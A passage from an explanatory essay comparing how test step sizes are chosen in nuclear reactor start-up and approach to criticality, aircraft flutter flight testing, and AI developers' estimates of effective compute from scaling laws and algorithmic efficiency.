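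The procedure does not specify how close the extrapolation must be to the prediction. Under the procedure, inspectors should focus on core quantities such as peak heat output and the margin for shutting the reactor down, but people still make the final judgement of what is prudent.

### Time at each level

The NRC's start-up guide recommends that tests last long enough, where practical, for equipment to reach its normal equilibrium temperatures and pressures. A pump that works for an hour may fail once it is fully hot. Longer tests also expose "run-in" failures, which faults in design, manufacture or installation cause early in a component's life. The hold length therefore depends on how quickly the plant settles, much as the observation window in a drug trial should depend on how quickly side effects appear.

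However, a long hold at high power makes some faults harder to repair. Fission leaves radioactive products in the fuel, and according to the guide, workers can correct design and construction problems more easily before many of these products build up. A day at 25% power creates roughly a quarter as many as a day at full power. This favors looking for faults early and at low power, and supports the guide's advice to finish power ascension without undue delay. It does not explain why the first hold should be at 25% instead of 20% or 30%.

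When the Tennessee Valley Authority started Watts Bar Unit 2 in 2016, it paused at 30%, 50% and 75% of rated power and carried out more than 40 tests, according to Larson in *Watts Bar Unit 2 Nuclear Plant Completes Power Ascension Testing*. On August 30 a transformer fire in the switchyard, which connects the plant to the grid, interrupted the programme. The fire did not affect the unit's own systems, but the damaged transformer had to be replaced, and the new one entered service on September 26. Four days later the unit completed its last test, a sudden loss of half its electrical load, and returned to full power. It still had to run at full power for at least 20 days before commercial operation.

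### Smaller steps towards criticality

Operators take much finer steps on the way to first criticality, and they base each one on measurements. The central quantity is the multiplication factor *k*, the average number of fissions that each fission directly causes. The reactor is critical when *k* equals 1. Slightly above 1, the reaction grows slowly enough to control because some neutrons emerge late, seconds after the fission. Above about 1.0065 in uranium-235 fuel, the reaction can grow without these late neutrons, and it quickly becomes too fast for control rods to manage.

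Below criticality, operators put a neutron source in the core. If the source supplies *S* neutrons, the successive generations add up to

*S*(1 + *k* + *k*² + …) = *S*/(1 − *k*).

The subcritical multiplication *M* is 1/(1 − *k*), where *k* is the neutron multiplication factor. *M* is 10 when *k* is 0.9 and 100 when *k* is 0.99. The neutron count is awkward to extrapolate because it rises towards infinity as the reactor approaches criticality, so operators use its inverse, which falls towards zero. They divide the initial count by the current count, plot the result against rod position or fuel mass, and draw a line through the last two points. The line reaches zero at the predicted critical point.

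TU Dresden's *Critical Experiment* (2015), the instructions for an exercise on a training reactor, turns this plot into a rule for step size. Students slowly lift the lower half of the core towards the upper half. After each move they predict the critical position from two detectors and use the earlier prediction. The next move may cover at most half the remaining distance:

Δ*x* ≤ (*x*₍critical₎ − *x*)/2.

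No step may exceed 10 mm. The steps are equal while the predicted critical position is more than 20 mm away, and after that each can be at most half the remaining distance. Schneiderman's steps shrank towards a maximum fixed before the trial, whereas the students re-estimate the critical position after every step.

The count rates in the table come from a worked example in *Subcritical Multiplication* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy handbook. The last two columns apply the half-distance rule to these rates, without the 10 mm cap.

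| Rods withdrawn (inches) | Counts per second | Initial count ÷ current count | Predicted critical point (inches) | Furthest next position under the half rule (inches) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 1.000 | – | – |
| 2 | 55 | 0.909 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 67 | 0.746 | 13.2 | 8.6 |
| 6 | 86 | 0.581 | 13.1 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 120 | 0.417 | 13.1 | 10.5 |
| 10 | 192 | 0.260 | 13.3 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 500 | 0.100 | 13.2 | 12.6 |

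The reactor goes critical with the rods withdrawn about 13 inches, but the first two readings predict 22. Withdrawing the rods from 2 inches by two-thirds of the predicted remaining distance would bring them to 15.3 inches, well past criticality. Withdrawing them by half that distance would bring them to 12. The half rule keeps the reactor below criticality as long as the prediction overstates the remaining distance by less than a factor of two, and here the factor is 20/11, or about 1.8. In general, a rule that allows a fraction *f* of the predicted distance tolerates an overestimate of up to a factor of 1/*f*. The one-half fraction therefore corresponds to a specific tolerance for error in the prediction, unlike the quarters or the modified Fibonacci percentages.

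TU Dresden's instructions call a curve "dangerous" if it starts flat and then drops sharply, because the early readings put the critical point too far away. If the curve drops early and then flattens, the readings put the critical point too close, which is safe. The shape depends largely on where the source and detectors are, so a badly placed detector can mislead operators even when it counts accurately. On a dangerous curve, each millimetre of movement may also have a much greater effect near criticality, which is the reason the instructions give for making the steps continuously smaller.

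Halving the remaining distance to criticality also gives operators a simple check, because the count rate roughly doubles each time. In another example from DOE's *Subcritical Multiplication*, the rate rises from 42 to 83 per second. nuceng.ca's *Approach to Critical* (2004) applies the same relationship to the Bruce B plant in Canada, where operators remove gadolinium, a neutron absorber. Ten halvings reduce an excess of 20 parts per million to 0.02 and raise the neutron level about a thousandfold, so operators can treat a rise of that size as a sign that the reactor is practically critical.

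After each step, operators need to wait for the neutron population to settle. According to DOE's *Reactor Theory (Reactor Operations)*, this usually takes one or two minutes, but longer as the reactor nears criticality. In TU Dresden's equation, the settling time is proportional to 1/(1 − *k*), so halving the distance to criticality doubles the wait. Operators who read the count too soon get too low a figure and overestimate that distance, which can make the next step look safer than it is, as late toxicity can in drug trials.

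The size of the first fuel addition depends on calculation because there is no measured trend yet. NC State's *Procedure for Critical Experiment*, written for the Raleigh Reactor in North Carolina, gives a predicted critical mass of 715 grams of uranium-235, plus or minus 50. The staff were to add 400 grams first, more than half the predicted amount, then 100 grams, then further amounts, making a new estimate each time. Within 5% of the critical mass, they would switch to small additions. Investigators in a cancer trial start at a tenth of the mouse dose because they are much less confident in their forecast.

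The Raleigh team expected no hazard from exceeding the critical mass, because the reaction would weaken strongly as the fuel solution warmed up. They worried instead that neutrons would make parts of the reactor radioactive before people had finished working on them. A large first addition was therefore easier to accept than it would be in a system where crossing the limit causes immediate harm.

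Sometimes the smallest possible step is too large. In a training exercise described by NCSP (2021), the US Nuclear Criticality Safety Program, participants stack uranium foils between plastic plates and can add only whole units. Before an addition that they expect to take the stack past criticality, they estimate

*k* = (foils after the addition ÷ estimated foils needed for criticality)⁰·³⁰.

If they estimate that criticality needs 20.8 foils, they can expect the 21st to give a *k* of about 1.003, which is controllable. If it needs only 20.4, the same foil gives about 1.009, which exceeds the 1.0065 mentioned above. The half rule cannot help because they cannot add half a foil. The estimate also depends on the exponent, and the course slides include the question of whether 0.30 is the best value.

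Steps need not shrink during power ascension as they do during the approach to criticality. As the reactor nears criticality, the neutron count gives an increasingly strong signal, and a small extra movement of the control rods can have a large effect. Once the reactor is producing power, many of the quantities that matter rise roughly in proportion to it, and the automatic shutdown guards against a sudden excess. The plant is also meant to run at rated power for years, so operators do not need to halve the remaining gap at each step.

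### Raising the rated power

After some years of operation, a plant owner may ask to run the reactor above its original rating, a change called a power uprate. NRC's *Generic Guidelines for Extended Power Uprate Testing Programs* (2002 draft, formally issued in August 2006 according to NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports*) divides uprates into three groups. Increases of less than 2% come from measuring power more accurately. "Stretch" uprates are typically up to 7% and generally need no major plant changes. Extended uprates have reached 20% and usually require significant changes to equipment outside the reactor, such as the steam and power-generating systems.

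Even the largest of these increases is smaller than one of the quarter steps in the original start-up. The draft still calls for the operator to repeat, or justify omitting, every power-ascension test first done at 80% or more of the original rating and any lower-power test whose results the uprate invalidates. A modest increase can take the plant beyond the range in which the original tests confirmed the design.

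Operators can justify omitting a test by citing experience from plants with comparable equipment and power levels. They must also consider how much of the safety margin the uprate uses. Suppose the calculated peak pressure in an accident was 80 units before the uprate, with a limit of 100. If the new calculation gives 81, the margin falls from 20 to 19, a reduction of 5%. The draft normally treats a reduction of less than about 10% as minimal. This criterion measures the step by its effect on the remaining margin, so the same rise in power may need more testing at one plant than at another.

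Some effects of higher power can begin suddenly. In a boiling-water reactor, steam passes through a dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets. Steam flowing past the opening of a side pipe can resonate, like air blown across the neck of a bottle, and the pressure waves shake the dryer and can damage it. An uprate raises the steam flow above any level at which the plant has run. Because the resonance may begin only at a certain steam speed, quiet operation at a lower power is limited evidence that the next level will also be quiet.

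In its start-up guide, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asks operators to monitor the dryer and steam pipes as power rises. Tests done only at the hold points would miss a resonance that begins between them. If the data indicate that the structure might reach its limits during the ascent, operators must reduce power to an acceptable level. They must then recalculate the loads and show that the dryer can withstand them before raising power again.

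## Flight test and steps in Mach number and dynamic pressure

An aircraft structure, like the steam dryer in an uprated reactor, can start to vibrate dangerously at a speed it has never reached. Test teams most fear flutter, a vibration that reinforces itself. *Structures Flight Test Handbook* (Norton, 1990), a training manual for US Air Force engineers, describes how flutter can build up in a wing whose aileron (the hinged surface along its rear edge) has its centre of gravity behind the hinge. When the wing bends upwards, the aileron lags and its rear edge drops. This adds lift, which bends the wing further. The reverse happens on the way down. If the aileron's swinging and the wing's bending have the same natural frequency, each cycle can be larger than the last.

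Damping, the rate at which a vibration dies away, reaches zero at the flutter speed. Above that speed the vibration grows, often until the structure breaks. Test teams therefore watch for falling damping as they expand the flight envelope, the set of speeds and altitudes at which the aircraft may fly.

Early aviators had no such procedure. According to Kehoe, they flew a new aircraft to its maximum speed to show that it was stable. In 1935 Von Schlippe ran the first formal flutter test in Germany. He shook an aircraft at increasing speeds and plotted the size of its response, which grows as damping falls. Test teams in Germany used his method successfully until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 fluttered and crashed during tests, probably because the equipment for shaking the aircraft and recording its response was inadequate.

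### Mach number and dynamic pressure

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US civil aircraft, states in *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) that control surfaces such as ailerons can flutter at any speed. Wings and tails are more likely to flutter at high dynamic pressure and at Mach numbers close to 1, where shock waves form on parts of the aircraft. Norton adds that many kinds of flutter occur near Mach 1, where airflow is particularly hard to model. A team therefore has to choose its steps carefully in both dynamic pressure and Mach number.

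The two are linked. Dynamic pressure *q* is half the air density times the square of airspeed, and the square of the speed of sound is 1.4 times the static pressure *p* divided by the density. (Static pressure is the pressure of the undisturbed air at the aircraft's altitude.) Combining these gives

*q* = 0.7 *p* *M*²,

where *M* is the Mach number. The table applies the formula to a standard atmosphere.

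| Change in flight condition | Dynamic pressure before (kPa) | After (kPa) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.40 to 0.45 at sea level | 11.3 | 14.4 | 27% |
| Mach 0.80 to 0.85 at sea level | 45.4 | 51.2 | 13% |
| Mach 0.80 to 0.85 at 10,000 m | 11.8 | 13.4 | 13% |
| Descent from 10,000 m to 5,000 m at Mach 0.80 | 11.8 | 24.2 | 104% |
| Descent from 5,000 m to sea level at Mach 0.80 | 24.2 | 45.4 | 88% |

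A fixed step of 0.05 in Mach number raises dynamic pressure by a larger percentage at low speed than at high speed. At sea level, though, the step up from Mach 0.80 adds almost twice as many kilopascals as the step up from Mach 0.40.

At 10,000 m, the static pressure is only about a quarter of its sea-level value, so an aircraft at Mach 0.80 has roughly the same dynamic pressure as one at Mach 0.41 at sea level. Testers therefore often start high, where they can approach the speed of sound while the air loads are still light, then hold the Mach number and descend into denser air. Any problem that appears on the way to a higher Mach number arises under modest loads, and if one appears during the descent, testers know that the Mach number did not change.

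Steps in altitude need as much care as steps in speed. Near 10,000 m, descending by about 800 m at Mach 0.80 raises dynamic pressure as much as accelerating from Mach 0.80 to 0.85 at constant altitude.

For small aircraft, FAA (2004) recommends testing at at least two altitudes, where this suits the design. The higher is about 75% of the aircraft's service ceiling or the altitude where its speed limit changes from an airspeed to a Mach number. The lower, for high dynamic pressure, is about 9,000 feet (2,700 m), which leaves the crew room to escape by parachute. Even that may be too low for a fast aircraft that must dive at 10,000 feet per minute to reach its test speed, because it would hit the ground in 54 seconds.

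### One test point

At each test point, the pilot first stabilises the aircraft at the chosen speed and altitude. The team then makes the structure vibrate. Pilots of small aircraft usually do this with sharp movements of the controls. Larger programmes have used oscillating vanes, moving weights or electronic signals to the control surfaces. In a frequency sweep, the exciter runs through a range of frequencies, and the structure responds most strongly at its natural frequencies. On the F-14 fighter, one sweep from 5 to 50 cycles per second (Hz) took 15 seconds.

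The team can then hold the exciter at one natural frequency, stop it abruptly and record how the vibration dies away. If the vibration halves in size in *n* cycles, FAA's formulas give a damping value of

*g* = 0.693/(π*n*) ≈ 0.22/*n*.

A vibration that halves in two cycles has a damping of 0.11, and one that takes seven cycles has a damping of about 0.03. Engineers on the ground plot frequency and damping against airspeed or Mach number, extend the curves to the next planned point, and advise the test director whether to clear it.

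Kehoe reports two cases in which this worked. When the US Air Force tested a KC-135 tanker with upturned wingtips, two vibrations at 2.6 and 3.0 Hz began to interact as airspeed rose. Their damping fell gradually, and the team stopped when it was no longer safe to continue. In the other test, of an F-16 fighter carrying missiles, bombs and fuel tanks, a straight line through the damping measurements closely predicted the onset of instability. The team could check this prediction in flight because the vibration stops growing at a limited size, but the same check would be too dangerous with destructive flutter.

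The method depends on shaking the structure hard enough. In 1986 a team tested the Transavia PL12, a light aircraft, using control movements and natural turbulence, and found no flutter. On a later flight in rough weather, the rudder and tail boom oscillated violently. According to the FAA, this can happen when friction in the control system's cables and rods absorbs much of the energy of small movements but proportionally less of large ones, so a system that is stable when shaken gently can become unstable when shaken hard.

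Weak shaking can also cause a false alarm. On an F-16XL, turbulence excited only one of the main vibrations well and gave consistently lower damping estimates than a powered exciter. A team relying on turbulence might shorten its steps or stop early because of poor data.

### How far to the next point

The FAA wants testers to start at low airspeed and base later increments on the speeds the aircraft has already flown. Up to the highest of those speeds, they should test enough points to establish a trend. Beyond it, they should use smaller increments and test no more than two new speeds at any one altitude per flight. They should also use more increments between the design cruise speed and the design dive speed, which is the highest speed the designers planned for.

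The FAA's 2024 guidance for airliners also doesn't specify a step size in knots or Mach number. The FAA asks testers to look for a clear trend in damping with speed and, if they can't find one, to test enough points to be satisfied that there is no adverse trend. A team with scattered data therefore needs more points than one whose data follow a smooth curve.

The limit is two speeds per flight because a small-aircraft team may record its data on board and analyse them after landing. The team would then fly a third or fourth new speed without having examined the results from the earlier ones. The FAA accepts more points per flight if the team has telemetry (radio transmission of measurements to the ground) and analyses the data in real time. It also warns that crews want to get flutter tests over with and tend to skip speed points, and it advises them to write a flight plan beforehand and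 follow it closely.

The FAA's guidance is more specific about when to stop. A gradual threefold rise in the peak response, or a rapid twofold rise, should normally end the test until the team has inspected the aircraft and its instruments. This rule accompanies a method in which damping is inversely proportional to peak response for a constant shaking force. A threefold rise therefore means that damping has fallen to a third of its earlier value, and a twofold rise means that it has fallen to half. The rapid rise needs a lower threshold because damping that is falling quickly could reach zero sooner.

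| | Gradual rise | Rapid rise |
|---|---|---|
| Speed range | 150 to 350 knots | 250 to 280 knots |
| Peak response | 10 to 30 units | 20 to 40 units |
| Damping left, as a share of the first value | one third | one half |
| Speed at which a straight line reaches zero damping | 450 knots | 310 knots |
| Distance remaining | 100 knots | 30 knots |

In the second example, the aircraft has more of its damping left but is much closer to flutter. A single minimum damping value would not show this difference. The US regulation for airliners, as the FAA amended it in August 2024, therefore requires tests to show both a proper margin of damping at all speeds up to the maximum flown and no large and rapid reduction in damping as the aircraft approaches that speed. The accompanying guidance does not set a minimum damping for flight tests, so engineers have to judge what margin is proper.

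Even when steps are well chosen, flutter can begin between two test points. Kehoe considers the acceleration from one point to the next the most critical part of the test. Engineers do not calculate damping until the aircraft is steady again, so during the acceleration they watch the vibration traces and rely on experience, and they may see flutter only as it happens. Kehoe recommended developing continuous, real-time monitoring of stability, which would cover the acceleration as well and make stabilised test points unnecessary.

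### The 15 percent margin

FAA rules require the manufacturer of a US airliner to show that the aircraft is free of flutter within its design dive envelope enlarged by 15% in equivalent airspeed, both at constant altitude and at constant Mach number. Equivalent airspeed is the speed at which an aircraft at sea level would have the same dynamic pressure. Dynamic pressure is proportional to the square of that speed, so the margin in dynamic pressure is about 32% (1.15² ≈ 1.32).

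To reach the edge of this larger envelope, the aircraft would have to fly faster at constant altitude or descend at constant Mach number, and some of the points it would have to descend to are below sea level. For example, if an aircraft's dive envelope reached Mach 0.80 at sea level, the extended envelope would include Mach 0.80 at the air density of a standard atmosphere about 2,400 m below sea level. Pilots cannot test that point. They fly to the maximum speed chosen for the flight demonstration, and engineers normally cover the rest by calculation, sometimes supported by wind-tunnel tests.

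The 15% is therefore a buffer above the design dive speed, which is already higher than the speeds allowed in normal service. If the calculated flutter speed is just outside the extended envelope, the true flutter speed can be up to 13% lower than calculated before it falls inside the original envelope. Similarly, a reactor operator extrapolating to the shutdown setting checks a level above the next planned hold. Flight testers usually take steps much smaller than 15% in speed as they approach the maximum, but the regulation does not base those steps on this margin.

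In the mid-1940s, US regulators required a 20% flutter margin in equivalent airspeed, or 44% in dynamic pressure, based on research by the Army Air Corps. They later revised the margins, but the current guidance gives no calculation for the 15%. Test teams have also used 15% when setting the edge of an envelope from flight data. Tech Briefs describes edges placed where damping trends suggested that flutter might be near, with that margin allowed for error.

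The FAA lets manufacturers use a smaller envelope for many unlikely failures, such as a broken engine support, than for normal flight. At high altitude, its boundary can be as little as 0.05 in Mach number above the design cruise limit, unless the dive envelope extends further. From Mach 0.85, that would raise dynamic pressure by about 12%.

### Using frequency as well as damping

Damping can stay almost unchanged until flutter is close, while the natural frequencies move towards each other much earlier. In 1964 Zimmerman and Weissenburger published a way to combine frequency and damping in a single quantity, the flutter margin, and FAA suggests using it alongside the usual damping plots. (Norton uses the same term for something else, the gap between the flutter speed and the aircraft's maximum permitted speed.)

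Their method treats flutter as an interaction between two vibrations, which together obey an equation of the form

*s*⁴ + *a*₃*s*³ + *a*₂*s*² + *a*₁*s* + *a*₀ = 0.

Engineers can calculate the four coefficients from the measured frequencies and decay rates. The flutter margin is

*F* = *a*₂(*a*₁/*a*₃) − (*a*₁/*a*₃)² − *a*₀.

*F* is positive while both vibrations die away and reaches zero at flutter. If the Mach number stays constant, *F* is approximately quadratic in dynamic pressure. Three test points are therefore enough to draw the curve and find where it reaches zero, although more points reduce the effect of measurement errors.

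Consider a simplified structure whose two vibrations have frequencies of 3 and 5 Hz on the ground and always decay at the same slow rate. The formula then reduces to about

*F* ≈ [(*f*₂² − *f*₁²)/2]²,

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the frequencies. The table gives the values that a team would measure as dynamic pressure rises, on a scale where the two frequencies meet at 100.

| Dynamic pressure | Lower frequency (Hz) | Higher frequency (Hz) | Damping of lower | Damping of higher | Flutter margin *F* |
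|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 | 0.053 | 0.032 | 64 |
| 40 | 3.11 | 4.93 | 0.051 | 0.032 | 54 |
| 60 | 3.26 | 4.84 | 0.049 | 0.033 | 41 |
| 80 | 3.49 | 4.67 | 0.046 | 0.034 | 23 |
| 90 | 3.68 | 4.53 | 0.044 | 0.035 | 12 |

The structure flutters at a dynamic pressure of 100.3, but the damping values look reassuring throughout. A straight line through the last two values for the lower vibration reaches zero at about 280, and the damping of the higher vibration is rising. The flutter margin can be used to predict flutter accurately much earlier. A quadratic curve through its first three values, from the ground to a dynamic pressure of 60, reaches zero at 100.

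The calculation is sensitive to measurement errors. If the team's measurement of the higher frequency at 60 is 1% too high, the same three points predict flutter at about 116. This error is dangerous because it makes the predicted limit too high, so a team should not take a large step towards that limit based on only three points. It should add new measurements to the curve as the test proceeds and check whether the prediction settles.

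The method also assumes that no third vibration takes part in the flutter and that the air forces do not change with Mach number as the aircraft accelerates. Either assumption may be wrong. Descending at constant Mach number removes the need for the second, which is another advantage of starting high.

### The flutterometer

Rick Lind and Marty Brenner of NASA developed the flutterometer to predict the onset of flutter from a test point well below it. The tool starts with a mathematical model of the aircraft and uses flight data to estimate how wrong the model could be. It then calculates the lowest dynamic pressure at which flutter could occur given that error. For example, if the model predicted flutter at a dynamic pressure of 100, but errors consistent with the flight data could lower that to 85, the team would plan its next step as if the limit were 85.

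Tech Briefs presents the tool as a supplement to damping trends, which it calls traditional but unreliable. With both, a team may be able to take larger steps where the tool predicts a large safety margin. The benefit depends on the quality of the model and on whether the estimated error range covers the model's actual error. A model that omits an important vibration could still indicate that an unsafe step is safe.

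NASA flew the Aerostructures Test Wing, a small wing and boom mounted beneath an F-15B, to study flutter without relying on a full-size aircraft (Tech Briefs). In *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2003), Lind and Brenner recommend using the flutterometer for cautious early estimates, then relying heavily at high speed on methods based directly on flight data to find the exact flutter speed. The basis for choosing the next step thus shifts from the model to the measurements as the aircraft approaches the limit.

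### When flutter comes abruptly

Norton distinguishes two kinds of flutter by how steeply damping falls as airspeed increases. If damping falls gradually, testers get a warning and may be able to recover after flutter begins. In what Norton calls explosive flutter, damping disappears so quickly that testers get very little warning.

Whether a step in airspeed is small enough depends on how fast damping changes over it. If damping is 0.03 at the last test point and then falls by 0.0005 per knot, flutter is 60 knots away. If it falls by 0.006 per knot, flutter is 5 knots away, and a 10-knot step would take the aircraft past it. Kehoe warns that an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots, and doubts that current techniques can predict sudden changes between test points in time to avoid flutter.

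The simplified structure in the table above is an extreme case. Its damping stays well above zero until a dynamic pressure of 100, then falls to zero by 100.3. For an aircraft flying at 400 knots, that is a difference of less than 1 knot. No team could take steps that small over the whole envelope, so it would have to notice the frequencies getting closer to each other.

The FAA notes that damping can also rise sharply and then fall sharply, leading to violent flutter. Yet its guidance lets a team test more than two new speeds per flight if damping is very high or continuously increasing, provided nothing in the data suggests that the trend is about to change. The data may show no such sign before an abrupt fall, so the FAA also wants a reliable analysis before the flight tests to identify which vibrations might behave this way.

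During the first flutter tests of the Boeing KC-135, the vertical tail began to flutter, but the vibration was limited in size. The pilot raised the spoilers (panels on the wing that increase drag) to slow down, which made the vibration worse. The structure held together while the tail moved through 24 to 36 inches for 46 seconds, until the aircraft slowed below its flutter speed.

In 1988, severe flutter tore off the upper half of the fin and rudder of an E-6A, a US Navy aircraft derived from the Boeing 707. Norton reports that the aircraft suffered nearly identical damage on its next flight, in 1989. In 1990, engineers still had not identified how the flutter arose. Norton does not record the damping measured beforehand, so we cannot tell whether damping fell steeply or the test missed a gradual fall. The people planning the second flight had direct evidence of the speed at which flutter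 had occurred, but still did not stop short of it. Without an explanation for the first failure, they had no sound basis for deciding how close to that speed the aircraft could safely fly.

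## What effective compute measures

To estimate effective compute, a developer counts the computation it used, then estimates how much an older method would have needed for the same result. The estimate depends on which older method the developer chooses and what it counts as the same result. Effective compute therefore cannot be measured as directly as airspeed, which a pilot reads from an instrument, or reactor power, which an operator calculates from the plant's heat output.

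### Training compute and test loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers carry out while training a model. A language model contains a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In its main training run, known as pre-training, it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate that this takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. Training compute is therefore roughly

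*C* ≈ 6*ND*,

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations.

To measure how well a model predicts, researchers give it text it has not seen and calculate its test loss. This is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the token that came next. A loss of 3 means the model typically gave that token a probability of about 5%.

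Kaplan and colleagues trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell steadily as compute rose. With the best model size for each compute budget, loss was proportional to *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵. Researchers call such a relation a scaling law. The table applies it to a model that starts with a loss of 3.

| Rise in compute | Fall in loss | New loss | Typical probability of the right token |
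|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3.00 | 5.0% |
| 2x | 3% | 2.90 | 5.5% |
| 4x | 7% | 2.80 | 6.1% |
| 6x | 9% | 2.74 | 6.4% |

Halving the loss would take about a million times as much compute.

### Two definitions of effective compute

Anthropic (2023) counted improvements to both pre-training and fine-tuning as better methods, and planned to track effective compute using measures of capability such as test loss. In 2024, Google described effective compute as a measure of performance that uses scaling laws to combine model size, dataset size, algorithmic progress and compute. Neither company's definition specified a reference method, test text or formula.

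A developer could train several small models with an older method, plot their losses against compute and extend the curve. Suppose the curve gives a loss of 3.00 at one unit of compute and follows the 0.05 exponent. The developer then trains a model with two units of compute and better methods, and its loss is 2.74. The older method would have needed six units to reach that loss. Effective compute has therefore risen sixfold, with a factor of two from extra computation and a factor of three from better methods.

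Because the curve is so flat, small errors in loss cause large errors in effective compute. A loss reading that is 1% too high makes effective compute look about 18% too low, and one that is 3.5% too high hides a doubling. Developers can measure loss precisely on a fixed text, but Kaplan and colleagues note that loss also depends on how the software splits text into tokens. A developer that changes the splitting method between models has to correct for it before comparing them.

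### What later scaling research changed

Researchers have since added a floor to the scaling law. Even a perfect model could not predict every next token, because text is partly unpredictable. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, give the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues proposed in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β.

*E* is the floor, and the other two terms are the extra loss from having a finite model and finite data. More compute reduces only that extra loss. For example, if the loss is 2.4 and the floor is 1.9, removing a fifth of the extra loss lowers the total by only 4%. The percentages in the table come from a formula without a floor, so they are rough guides for recent models.

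*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats scaling laws as local empirical models whose slope can differ between experiments. According to *What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025), it is still unclear why cross-entropy loss follows a power law. AI developers who extend a loss curve are relying on past regularity, without the kind of physical reason that flight-test engineers have for fitting a quadratic curve to the flutter margin.

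Hoffmann and colleagues also changed the advice on model size. They found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, which explains Google's estimate that a 6x step makes a model only 2 to 2.5 times as large. Compute is proportional to the product of the two, so each should grow as the square root of compute. The square root of 6 is 2.45, near the top of Google's range. Google didn't explain the lower end, but better methods could account for it. If they supply a factor of 1.5, computation has to rise only fourfold, and the model doubles in size.

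Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models, with model size growing as *C*⁰·⁷³. Under that rule, six times the compute would call for a model 3.7 times as large. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, attribute the difference to the earlier experiments' small models, uncounted parameters and fixed-length warm-up phase. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduces the earlier result with these choices, including a warm-up of about 1.57 billion tokens for every model.

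### From loss to ability

Test loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can hide a large change in a rare subject. Suppose one token in 10,000 concerns a dangerous laboratory technique, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 4 to 1. The typical probability it gives the right token rises from 2% to 37%, but its overall loss falls by only 0.0003, compared with 0.10 from doubling compute in the earlier example. An evaluator therefore has to test the dangerous ability itself, which may also appear suddenly, but can use the loss to help decide when to run that test.

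Some researchers use benchmark scores instead of loss. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, on which GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. In three families of Meta's Llama models, the score rose on average by 0.168 times the natural logarithm of the factor by which training compute increased. At that rate, a 4x step adds about 0.23, or a little over a fifth of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. A 2x step adds 0.12 and a 6x step adds 0.30.

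Ho and colleagues also relate the scale to the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. Together, the two relations imply that a model can complete tasks about 1.5 times as long after a 2x step, 2.4 times as long after 4x and 3 times as long after 6x. Task length is easier to interpret than a 7% fall in loss, but it describes general ability on benchmarks, and a model could gain much more or much less in a specific dangerous skill. Ho and colleagues call such interpretations fairly speculative and acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do.

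### The choice of older method

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines effective compute as training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. The formula is simple if a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the proportion saved by some methods changes with scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to bring the loss down to 3.4 above the floor, and 29 times as much to bring it down to 2.5 above the floor.

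Such differences affect how often a developer has to run its tests. Suppose loss falls as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁵ with the reference method and as *C*⁻⁰·⁰⁶ with the new one. Quadrupling computation with the new method then raises effective compute by a factor of 4^(0.06/0.05), or about 5.3. A developer that tests after every fourfold rise in effective compute would have to test after only 3.2 times as much computation. If it made the new method its reference, it could wait until computation had quadrupled. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that progress can look exponential or zero depending on the reference.

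Their largest models had only about 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that they extrapolated the results over about five orders of magnitude in compute. Their finding shows that the choice of reference can matter, but the estimate of how much it matters at the scale of current models is less reliable.

Gains from separate improvements don't simply multiply. Gundlach and colleagues measured a combined gain of 7.9x from changes whose individual gains would multiply to 21.7x. A developer that estimated each improvement separately and multiplied the results would overstate its effective compute. It would then test too early, which is safer than testing too late, but it would spend more on testing.

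Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger "teacher" model, causes a further difficulty. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capability with about 3% of the training compute. The small model appears extremely efficient only because the count leaves out the teacher's training. Distillation also may not help a developer surpass its best existing model.

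### How fast methods improve

Researchers disagree widely about how quickly efficiency grows. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a leading image classification model of 2012, fell by a factor of 44 in seven years, so efficiency grew about 1.7x a year.

Algorithmic efficiency for language models is usually estimated to grow about 3x a year. Ho and colleagues derived this figure in 2024 from more than 200 evaluations of models published between 2012 and 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training. They also assumed that efficiency depended only on the date, as if all developers had equally good methods at any given time. An Epoch AI author who worked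 on the estimate now calls that assumption clearly false and cites a critic's argument that growth could be up to nine times slower.

The 2025 study of benchmarks by Ho and colleagues gives a central estimate of 6x a year for progress from better methods. They used the Llama families to estimate how much capability comes from extra compute alone, then attributed the remaining progress to methods. The result depends heavily on which family they used. It is 5x with Llama 1, 4x with Llama 2 and 20x with Llama 3.1, and the full range is 1x to 50x. They trusted the Llama 3.1 figure less but had no strong reason to exclude it.

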